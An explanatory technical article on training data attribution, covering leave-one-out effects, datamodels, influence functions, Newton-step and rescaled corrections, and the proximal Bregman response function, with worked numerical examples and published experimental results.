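# Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK: tracing a model's behaviour to its training examples, and what this costs for large language models

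## What it means to attribute a model's behaviour to a training example

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behaviour to its training examples. For a given output, such as a sentence written by a language model, an attribution method assigns each training example an influence score, which estimates how much that example changed the model's result on that output. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled or maliciously planted data, choose training data, and study how models generalise.

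Three methods have shaped the field. Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, use gradients and the curvature of the training loss to estimate what removing an example would do. TracIn, from 2020, adds up the effect an example had each time the model trained on it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a small regression on compressed gradients. All three avoid the exact calculation because it takes too much compute.

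### One training run, and one with an example missing

A network's parameters, written together as $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2 small, a language model common in attribution experiments, has 124 million of them. The loss $L(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $z$. For a language model it is usually the negative log-probability of a text, so a text that the model gives high probability has a low loss. The gradient $\nabla L(z;\theta)$ contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases.

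Training moves the parameters against the gradient. At step $t$ the training program draws a small batch of examples $B_t$, called a minibatch, averages their gradients, and takes a short step downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \,\frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{i \in B_t} \nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. A checkpoint is a copy of $\theta$ saved during training. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes the curvature of the loss. The same push moves the parameters a long way in a direction where the loss curves gently and hardly at all where it curves sharply.

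Call the output that someone wants to explain the query, $q$. The leave-one-out effect of training example $z_i$ on the query is

$$L(q;\theta_{-i}) - L(q;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ comes from training on all the data and $\theta_{-i}$ from training on everything except $z_i$. The number is positive if the loss rises when the example goes, which means that the example was helping. Influence scores here follow the same convention: a positive score means that including the example lowers the model's loss on the query. The literature is less consistent. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful example comes out negative when the measurement is a loss. Statisticians usually measure the effect of adding weight to an example, which also flips the sign, as Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Accuracy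 of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

The definition needs one full training run per example, plus one on the full dataset, so $n$ examples take $n+1$ runs (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field). This is tedious for a small classifier and unaffordable for a large language model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that building one openly documented 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or roughly $2.75 million at rental prices. At that price, measuring the leave-one-out effects of a thousand documents would cost about $2.75 billion.

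### Three questions that sound alike

The effect of one training example is different from how much the loss fell while the model was training on that example, and both are different from the effect of a group of examples. These three quantities can differ widely when the training data contains duplicates.

In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) consider two training examples that each halve the loss on a query whenever the model trains on them. The loss starts at 100, falls to 50 after one and to 25 after the other. Suppose the two are copies of the same text. Removing either copy and retraining leaves the loss at 50 instead of 25, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 25. Removing both leaves it at 100, a group effect of 75, which is more than the sum of the two single effects. Someone who instead tracked the loss during training would credit 50 to whichever copy came first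 and 25 to the other. With ten copies, removing one would raise the final loss by only about 0.1, while removing all ten would raise it by about 99.9.

| | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect of any one copy | 25 | about 0.1 |
| Effect of removing every copy | 75 | about 99.9 |
| Fall in loss at the first copy | 50 | 50 |
| Fall in loss at the last copy | 25 | about 0.1 |

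With ten copies, each copy's leave-one-out effect is close to zero, but removing all ten would make the loss about a thousand times higher. Such cases are common because large text collections are full of near-duplicates. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers a query that is itself a copy of a training example. Removing that training example can leave the prediction almost unchanged, even though one might expect it to be the most influential. The paper concludes that leave-one-out is not a gold standard.

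Redundancy also distorts rankings. Guu and colleagues point out that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so a hundred texts containing the same essential information can all rank below a single text containing something trivial but unique. Conversely, if a model can learn something only from two examples together, removing either one loses all of it, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice the effect of removing both.

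Most attribution methods ignore all of this and assume additivity, which means that a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. *STRIDE* (2026) makes the assumption explicit by treating attribution as a function of the set of examples removed, with leave-one-out as the case where the set has one member. Koh and colleagues tested the assumption on logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of related examples, each holding between 0.25% and 25% of the data, and compared the summed influence scores with the results of retraining. The sums ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually underestimated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. Logistic regression is also a much easier setting than a neural network.

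### Two runs on the same data

Two models trained on identical data will differ, because training starts from random parameters and visits the examples in random order. A random seed, the number that initialises the program's random choices, fixes both the starting parameters and the order. The leave-one-out effect is therefore a small difference between two noisy quantities.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how noisy the effect of removing a training example is. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, with and without each example, using ten seeds and five late checkpoints from each run. They tested whether each effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large from noise alone. On the digits, it averaged 0.33 when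 the starting parameters varied and 0.025 when only the batch order did. On the photographs, it averaged 0.69 when the starting parameters varied and 0.49 when only the batch order did. For a typical pair of photographs, chance could easily account for the apparent influence of one on the other. Pairs with a reliable effect were rare, even though the training sets were tiny and each example therefore had an unusually large influence on the model.

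Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset shifts the distribution of possible models very little, so it takes many runs to detect the shift. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error of an estimated effect takes about four times as many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on only 1,024 short texts. Under each seed, the runs with an example missing kept the same starting parameters and data order as the run on the full data, and the batch that had contained the example shrank from eight texts to seven.

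That pairing raises a question about what one is trying to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate two goals. Average-model attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave, on average over seeds, if the data changed. Single-model attribution predicts how this particular model would have behaved with its seed and data order held fixed. For average-model attribution, the expected squared error against any one retrained model splits into two parts:

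- the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can shrink;
- the variance of the outcome across seeds, which no method can touch, since the data did not cause it.

Fixing the seed and the order sets that variance to zero, so near-perfect prediction becomes possible in principle. The MAGIC method aims at this setting. The right goal depends on the use. A developer choosing data for the next training run needs the average effect. An investigator who wants to know why a deployed model produced a certain sentence needs the effect on that model, and the average over models that nobody trained is only indirectly relevant. The average can also miss an example's influence. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution of predictions barely moved the mean but made the runs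 disagree far more.

### Grading a set of scores

If the effect of removing one example is too small to detect above the noise, removing many at once gives a clearer signal. Park and colleagues used this idea in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which has become the standard test of attribution methods. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. Under additivity, a higher sum predicts a lower loss on the query. They then train a model on each subset and measure its actual loss on the query. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets, averaged over many queries.

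A training set might have four examples whose scores on a query are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.2 for D. We can draw three subsets from it, each with two examples.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 2 | 1.9 | 3 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |

For $m$ subsets without ties, the Spearman correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / \big(m(m^2-1)\big)$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Here the differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the LDS is $1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. A perfect ranking would give 1, and unrelated rankings would give 0 on average. Three subsets are far too few for a real test. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough.

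The LDS depends only on whether a method puts the random halves in the right order, so a method that underestimated every effect tenfold could still have an LDS of 1. Because each random half leaves out half of all the examples, a method can also do well by getting the total effects roughly right while misranking some individual examples, including those at the top of the list that a person would read.

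Seed noise also pulls the LDS towards zero, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. If $\nu$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the evaluator averages $R$ runs per subset, then the measured correlation is the noise-free correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+\nu/R}$. (The formula holds for ordinary correlation; rank correlation behaves much the same.) They estimated $\nu$ at 3.43 for an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. With five runs per subset, a common choice, a perfect method would score about 0.77 on the images and 0.96 on the text. The same LDS, such as 0.4, can therefore reflect rather different accuracy on different tasks.

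### Datamodels: fitting the scores to retrained models

There is a direct way to get scores with a high LDS, which is to fit them to retrained models in the first place. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this for image classifiers. They trained $m$ models on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ and recorded each model's output $f(S_j)$ on the query. For the output they used the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. Then they ran a linear regression to predict the output from which examples were present:

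$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta\cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f(S_j)\big)^2 + c\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

The vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each example in the subset and a 0 for each one outside it. The fitted weights $\beta$ are the influence scores. The last term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that any one query depends on few examples. Fitting the weights to 300,000 trained models without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting them to 10,000 with a well-chosen one.

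Such a score measures an example's average effect over many possible datasets, most of them very different from the one that produced the model in question. Take the two duplicates. A random half of a large dataset is about equally likely to contain both copies, only the first, only the second, or neither, and the corresponding losses are 25, 50, 50 and 100. The average loss is 75 without a given copy and 37.5 with it, so, leaving the penalty aside, each copy scores 37.5. That lies between the leave-one-out effect of 25 and the 50 credited to the first copy during training.

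The linear fit works well on real networks. When it was fitted to 300,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, its predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average output of 100 new models per subset. The scores also predicted the effects of less random changes. When Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98. However, the scores predict the average behaviour of many trained models, not the behaviour of any specific one.

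Park and colleagues call this approach an "oracle" for attribution, accurate but often too expensive to use. Training 300,000 CIFAR-10 models was feasible only because each took 17 seconds on one processor. Training Olmo 3 that many times would cost about $825 billion.

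## Influence functions: estimating removal without retraining

Influence functions need only one trained model. They measure how its parameters would change if one training example were weighted slightly differently, then extrapolate linearly to estimate the effect of removing that example.

Influence functions began as a way to study estimators, which are rules for computing a number from data, such as taking the mean. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) used essentially the first derivative of an estimator, which measures how far the estimate shifts when an observation at a given value gains a little weight. For the mean, this shift grows without limit as the observation moves further away, but a trimmed mean limits it by discarding the extremes. Louis Jaeckel of Bell Laboratories had described a closely related method, called the "infinitesimal jackknife",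 in 1972.

Statisticians soon applied the idea to individual data points. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg warned that a few cases can dominate a least-squares fit, so an analyst needs to find them. Their datasets were tiny; one 1980 example had 24 observations and 10 parameters. But Cook (1986) suggested that Hampel's influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in such diagnostics, since its definition relies on the true distribution behind the data.

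In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning, using a formula they credit to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

### Deriving the score

Suppose that training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Give one example, $z_i$, a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, and call the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$:

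$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(z_j;\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z_i;\theta)$$

Every example starts with weight $1/n$, so setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z_i$. We want to find the new minimum.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\varepsilon$

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla L(z_j;\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

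Since the left side stays at zero as $\varepsilon$ changes, its derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. Changing $\varepsilon$ affects the left side directly, through the factor in front of the last term, and indirectly, by moving the parameters. Differentiating both gives

$$\big[H + \varepsilon\, \nabla^2 L(z_i)\big]\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z_i) = 0$$

with everything evaluated at $\theta(\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the second term in the brackets disappears, which leaves

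$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

Multiplying this rate by $-1/n$ estimates the change in the parameters when the example goes:

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

The last step is the chain rule. If the parameters move a short distance, the query's loss changes by roughly its gradient times that movement:

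$$L(q;\theta_{-i}) - L(q;\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the influence score. (Koh and Liang's own version has the opposite sign and omits the $1/n$.)

The training gradient on the right is the example's pull on the parameters. It is small for an example that the model already fits well, and can be large for an outlier or a mislabelled example. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves gently, because moving in those directions raises the loss on the other examples less. The query gradient then measures how much this change affects the query's loss. An example can shift the model a long way and still score zero if the shift is in directions that leave the query's loss unchanged.

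Koh and Liang tested what happens without these factors on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they dropped the part of the training gradient that reflects how badly the model fits an example, many images with almost no influence appeared influential. When they dropped the inverse Hessian, because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, but many of the harmful images were actually 7s.

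We can score a whole training set against one query by computing $H^{-1}\nabla L(q;\theta)$ once and taking its dot product with each training gradient. Koh and Liang approximate this vector without writing out $H$, which for GPT-2 small would have about 15 quadrillion entries.

### Four numbers

The approximation is easy to check on a model with one parameter, $\theta$. The training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. The training loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 3$. The query is the number 5, and its loss is $\tfrac12(3-5)^2 = 2$.

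Removing the 6 and refitting moves the parameter to 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. The query's loss rises to $\tfrac12(2-5)^2 = 4.5$, so the leave-one-out effect is 2.5.

The influence function uses three derivatives at $\theta = 3$. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, the gradient of the loss on the query is $3 - 5 = -2$, and the second derivative is 1 for every example, so $H = 1$. The predicted change in $\theta$ is $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times (-3) = -0.75$, and the predicted rise in the query's loss is $-2 \times -0.75 = 1.5$. Both predictions have the right sign but are too small in magnitude.

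| Number removed | Actual move | Predicted move | Leave-one-out effect | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.67 | +0.50 | −1.11 | −1.0 |
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.25 | −0.61 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −0.75 | +2.50 | +1.5 |

The scores put the four numbers in the right order. They also sum to zero, as they always do at an exact minimum of a loss with no penalty term, because the training gradients sum to zero there. Each score is therefore relative to the rest of the data, and some examples must be scored as harmful unless all the scores are zero.

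Every predicted move is three quarters of the actual one because the derivation set $\varepsilon$ to zero inside the brackets, which keeps the removed example's curvature in the Hessian. If we set $\varepsilon = -\tfrac14$ there instead, the Hessian becomes $1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$, and the predicted move becomes $-0.75 \div \tfrac34 = -1$, which equals the actual move.

With the correct move, the predicted rise in the loss is $-2 \times -1 = 2$, still 0.5 too low. The remaining error comes from the chain-rule step, which treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is a parabola. The omitted quadratic term is $\tfrac12 \times 1 \times (-1)^2 = 0.5$.

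Koh and colleagues split the error of influence functions in the same way, into a part from the outdated Hessian and a part from the curvature of the quantity being predicted. For the 6, a helpful example, both errors make the score too low. For the 1, a harmful example, the errors have opposite signs. Correcting the Hessian moves the prediction from −1 to −1.33, and adding the curvature brings it back to −1.11. This may help explain why, in their experiments on groups, the underestimation was consistent when removal raised the test loss but not when removal lowered it.

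### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first checked their scores on logistic regression, with 55,000 images of handwritten digits and 7,840 parameters. They chose a test digit that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest positive or negative scores, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the loss on the test digit closely matched the actual changes. These conditions are close to ideal for the method, because the training loss has a single minimum and each image is a tiny fraction of the data.

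They then tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network commonly used for images. It had 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of the digits. After 500,000 steps it had still not converged, and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term of 0.01. To test the predictions for the 100 most influential images, they removed each image and continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps, instead of retraining from scratch. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is encouraging for a neural network, but the model was very small, and continuing from trained parameters made the test easier by avoiding most of the noise from random starting points.

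A third test used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a corner where no derivative exists. Influence functions badly overestimated the effects of removing examples. When Koh and Liang computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, without changing the trained model, the correlation with actual retraining rose to 0.95.

### Finding bad data

In one demonstration, Koh and Liang deliberately damaged a dataset. They used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a logistic regression model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, leaving three returns among four children, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features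 had larger ones than the feature marking a patient as a child. But in the influence scores for a misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other training patient. The three who had returned pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

Someone looking for mislabelled data may have no particular query to explain, so Koh and Liang used each training example as its own query. The score estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if that example were left out of training. Mislabelled examples tend to score highly because the rest of the data contradicts their labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, and simulated a person checking emails in order of this score. Over 40 repeats, repairing the dataset this way took fewer checks than checking emails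 by highest loss or at random.

An attacker can also use the same derivatives to work out how to alter a training image. Koh and Liang took Google's Inception v3 image network, retrained only its last layer to separate dogs from fish, and searched for invisible changes to the training images that would make it misclassify a chosen test image. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 57% of the 591 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, and changing ten was enough for all but one. Each success required retraining on the altered data, so this is good evidence that the scores track real effects in this model. However, training only the last layer is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features.

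Researchers can also add up scores by source. Koh and colleagues did this for the crowdworkers who wrote MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another. With a simple logistic regression model, the rank correlation between the workers' predicted and actual effects was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

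### The one-step Newton correction

The fix that recovered the move of −1 works for any set $T$ of removed examples. We replace the full Hessian with the curvature of the examples that remain:

$$\theta_{-T} \;\approx\; \theta + \Big(\sum_{j \notin T} \nabla^2 L(z_j;\theta)\Big)^{-1} \sum_{i \in T} \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which approximates the loss by a quadratic and moves to the quadratic's minimum. If the loss really is quadratic, as in the four-number example, the step gives exactly the retrained parameters. Daryl Pregibon applied the correction to logistic regression in 1981 and found it remarkably accurate. Each new set of removed examples needs its own inverse, so the correction takes more computation than influence functions, which reuse one inverse for every set.

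When you remove a single example from a linear or logistic regression, you can get the Newton move by dividing the influence-function move by $1 - h_i$. Here $h_i$ is the example's leverage, the share (between 0 and 1) of the curvature in its own direction that the example contributes. In the four-number example each number contributes a quarter, so $h_i = \tfrac14$ and the Newton move is $-0.75 \div \tfrac34 = -1$.

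The correction matters more when a model has many parameters relative to its number of examples. In ordinary linear regression, the leverages sum to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average is 0.001 and the correction is negligible. With 5,000 parameters, it is 0.5, and influence functions underestimate a typical example's effect on the parameters by about half.

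Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, proved similarly that the influence score is approximately $1 - h_i$ times the true effect for a broad class of penalised regressions in which the numbers of parameters and examples grow together. They simulated logistic regression with twice as many parameters as examples. Under a weak penalty, the average leverage was about 0.69, so a typical score was only about a third of the true effect. The rankings were much more accurate. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings, was 0.88 for influence functions and at least 0.99 for the corrected scores. Under a strong penalty, which keeps leverage low, both methods ranked the examples perfectly. Their corrected score also evaluates the query's loss at the new parameters instead of using its gradient, which removes the curvature error and gives exactly 2.5 for the number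 6.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, extend the shortcut to groups by correcting each example separately and adding up the results:

$$\theta_{-T} \;\approx\; \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in T} \frac{1}{1-h_i}\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

This keeps the scores additive and takes little extra computation in such models, but it doesn't account for how the removed examples' curvatures combine. Removing both 3 and 6 from the four numbers lowers the mean by 1.5. Influence functions predict a fall of 0.75, rescaled influence functions predict 1, and a full Newton step predicts 1.5.

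They compared the methods on five classification tasks involving images, emails and sounds. They fitted logistic regression to between 512 and 3,294 features and removed 0.1% to 5% of the data. Rescaling brought the predictions much closer to the results of retraining on all five tasks, often about as close as the full Newton step, though it still made visible errors on the sounds. On a task separating cats from dogs, ordinary influence functions ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

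These results help explain why influence functions rank groups of examples so well but get the sizes of their effects wrong, a question Koh and colleagues had left open. If most examples have similar leverage, the scores are all too small by about the same factor, so their order stays the same. When leverage varies a lot, the order can change too. This is a problem when searching for planted data, because an unusual example can have high leverage, and influence functions then understate its effect the most. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled images to a training set, rescaled scores predicted the effect of removing them much more accurately.

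*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) works out how the errors grow in logistic regression on random data when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of parameters. When one example is removed, the influence function's error in the parameters is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of parameters, or about 100 with 10,000 parameters. When a large random group is removed, rescaling each example is not enough, but multiplying the total by $n/(n-k)$, where $k$ of the $n$ examples are removed, restores accuracy close to a Newton step's.

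### What the derivation assumes

The formula relies on several conditions, most of which deep networks violate:

- The training loss has a unique minimum. Otherwise retraining could end up at a different minimum, and the curvature around the current one would reveal nothing about it.
- Training has reached that minimum, so the gradients sum to zero. If it stopped slightly early, Koh and Liang show that a Newton step contains an extra movement from the unfinished training. That movement is approximately the same whichever example one reweights, so the scores can still be informative.
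- The Hessian exists and has an inverse. The support vector machine's sharp corner breaks the first part. The second fails if the loss is completely flat in some direction, as it must be in linear regression with more parameters than examples and no penalty. Damping makes the matrix invertible, but the scores then describe a slightly different problem.
- Removing the example changes little. The formula uses the curvature and the query's gradient at the original parameters, so both need to stay roughly constant on the way to the new ones.

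The last condition is hard to check without retraining. Earlier proofs of accuracy required the loss to curve upwards by a minimum amount everywhere. This fails even for logistic regression, where the curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. A penalty on large parameters guarantees some curvature, but in practice the penalty is so weak that the error bounds become useless. Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof requires enough curvature only near where the Newton step lands, a point one can find without retraining.

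## What influence functions measure in a neural network

Deep networks break most of the assumptions behind influence functions, and each failure affects the scores differently.

### How the assumptions fail

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit its data in many ways, and the starting parameters help determine which fit it finds. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and predicts $\theta_1$ for one input and $\theta_2$ for another, where both correct answers are 1. Starting from (0, 0), training ends at (1, 1). If we remove the second example and retrain from (0, 0), $\theta_2$ stays at 0, so training ends at (1, 0) and the model gets the second input wrong. But if we remove the example and continue training from (1, 1), the parameters don't change, because the model already fits the remaining example perfectly.

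Researchers call the first procedure a cold start and the second a warm start. Influence functions agree with the result of the warm start. At (1, 1) the second example's gradient is zero, so its score is zero for every query, even though the model learned the second answer only from that example.

Inverting the Hessian causes other problems. In a direction where the curvature is 0.0001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient by 10,000, so a tiny error can dominate the score. If the curvature is negative, the formula moves the parameters the wrong way along that direction, as though removing an example would make the model better at that example.

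Comparing a model before and after retraining without an example can misstate that example's effect if the original training stopped early. Suppose training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 stopped at $\theta = 2$, before reaching the minimum at 3. If we then remove the 6 and continue training, the parameter stays at 2, the mean of the other three numbers. The 6 appears to have no effect, but further training with it would have moved the parameter to 3.

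### Are influence functions fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how much this matters in practice in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They compared influence scores with the results of warm-start retraining on networks of increasing size, after checking that cold-start retraining gave similar correlations.

Their smallest network had a single hidden layer of five units and classified flowers in the Iris dataset, which has only 150 examples, so they could compute the Hessian exactly. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the influence scores of the most influential sixth of the training data with the results of retraining. The rank correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, and 0.51 when they trained without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered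 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.

On handwritten digits, again with weight decay, a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters had a correlation of 0.87 for the highest-loss test image, while ResNet-50, a much deeper network, had 0.22. The small network's correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer ResNet had a correlation of 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

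Basu and colleagues also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and found correlations below 0.15 for both of the test images they chose. But we can't conclude much about influence functions from this, because the retraining was unreliable. When they continued training for two epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

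Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They suggested that the original result came from too few repetitions. They also questioned the retraining procedure, because the test loss on handwritten digits jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where they had computed the scores. But they too found poor agreement in larger networks, which their work does not explain.

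### A curvature matrix with an inverse

The standard repair replaces the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. To see what this changes, we can split the Hessian into two parts. Let $f(\theta, x_j)$ be the network's outputs on training example $j$, $J_j$ the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $C_j$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

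$$H = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j J_j^{\top} C_j J_j}_{G} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \sum_a \frac{\partial L_j}{\partial f_a}\,\nabla^2 f_a(\theta, x_j)$$

where $a$ runs over the outputs. The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The second part comes from the curvature of the network itself, and it disappears if we treat the outputs as linear in the parameters.

Dropping the second part removes every negative eigenvalue if the loss is a convex function of the outputs. For any direction $v$, the curvature $v^{\top} G v$ is an average of terms $(J_j v)^{\top} C_j (J_j v)$, and convexity ensures that none of these terms is negative. Squared error is convex in the outputs, and so is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models.

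But $G$ can still be flat in many directions. Its rank, the number of directions with any curvature, is at most the number of examples times the number of outputs. Damping fixes this by adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. The influence score becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\theta)^{\top} (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) showed that the new formula closely approximates a quantity other than the leave-one-out effect. These two changes look like approximations made for convenience, each taking the score further from that effect.

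### The proximal Bregman response function

They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise a new objective, built around the trained parameters $\theta^s$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(\theta,x_j),\, f(\theta^s,x_j)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z_i;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. $D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new outputs lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old ones:

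$$D_j(y, y^s) = L_j(y) - L_j(y^s) - \nabla L_j(y^s)^{\top}(y - y^s)$$

For squared error, this term is half the squared distance between the new and old predictions. For cross-entropy, it equals, up to a constant, the training loss with the model's own predicted probabilities in place of the true labels. The trained model minimizes this term in both cases, even if its training had not finished.

The second term rewards a higher loss on the example we are removing. The third, which corresponds to damping, penalises any movement of the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its other behaviour and its parameters close to their current state.

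We can recover the influence score by taking a small step $\delta$ away from $\theta^s$. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, show that $G$ is the exact Hessian of the first term at $\theta^s$. The part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature is now multiplied by the change in the output gradients since $\theta^s$, which is zero at that point. To leading order, then, the objective is

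$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}(G+\lambda I)\,\delta \;-\; \tfrac1n \nabla L(z_i;\theta^s)^{\top}\delta$$

plus a constant. Its minimum is at $\delta = \tfrac1n (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^s)$, and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the damped score.

In the example where training stopped at 2, removing the 6 and continuing to train left the parameter at 2. The PBRF without damping moves the parameter down to 0.67, and the influence function predicts a move to 1. Both results indicate that the 6 raises the parameter.

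### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues broke the difference between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five steps. They removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs before and after each step. The table shows the results for two of their networks, a 20-layer ResNet trained on handwritten digits and a small transformer trained on newspaper text.

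| Source | What differs | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Cold start or warm start | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | Penalty on moving the parameters | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | True labels or the model's old predictions | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | The PBRF or its first-order approximation | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | Exact inverse or an approximate one | 0.002 | 3.3 |

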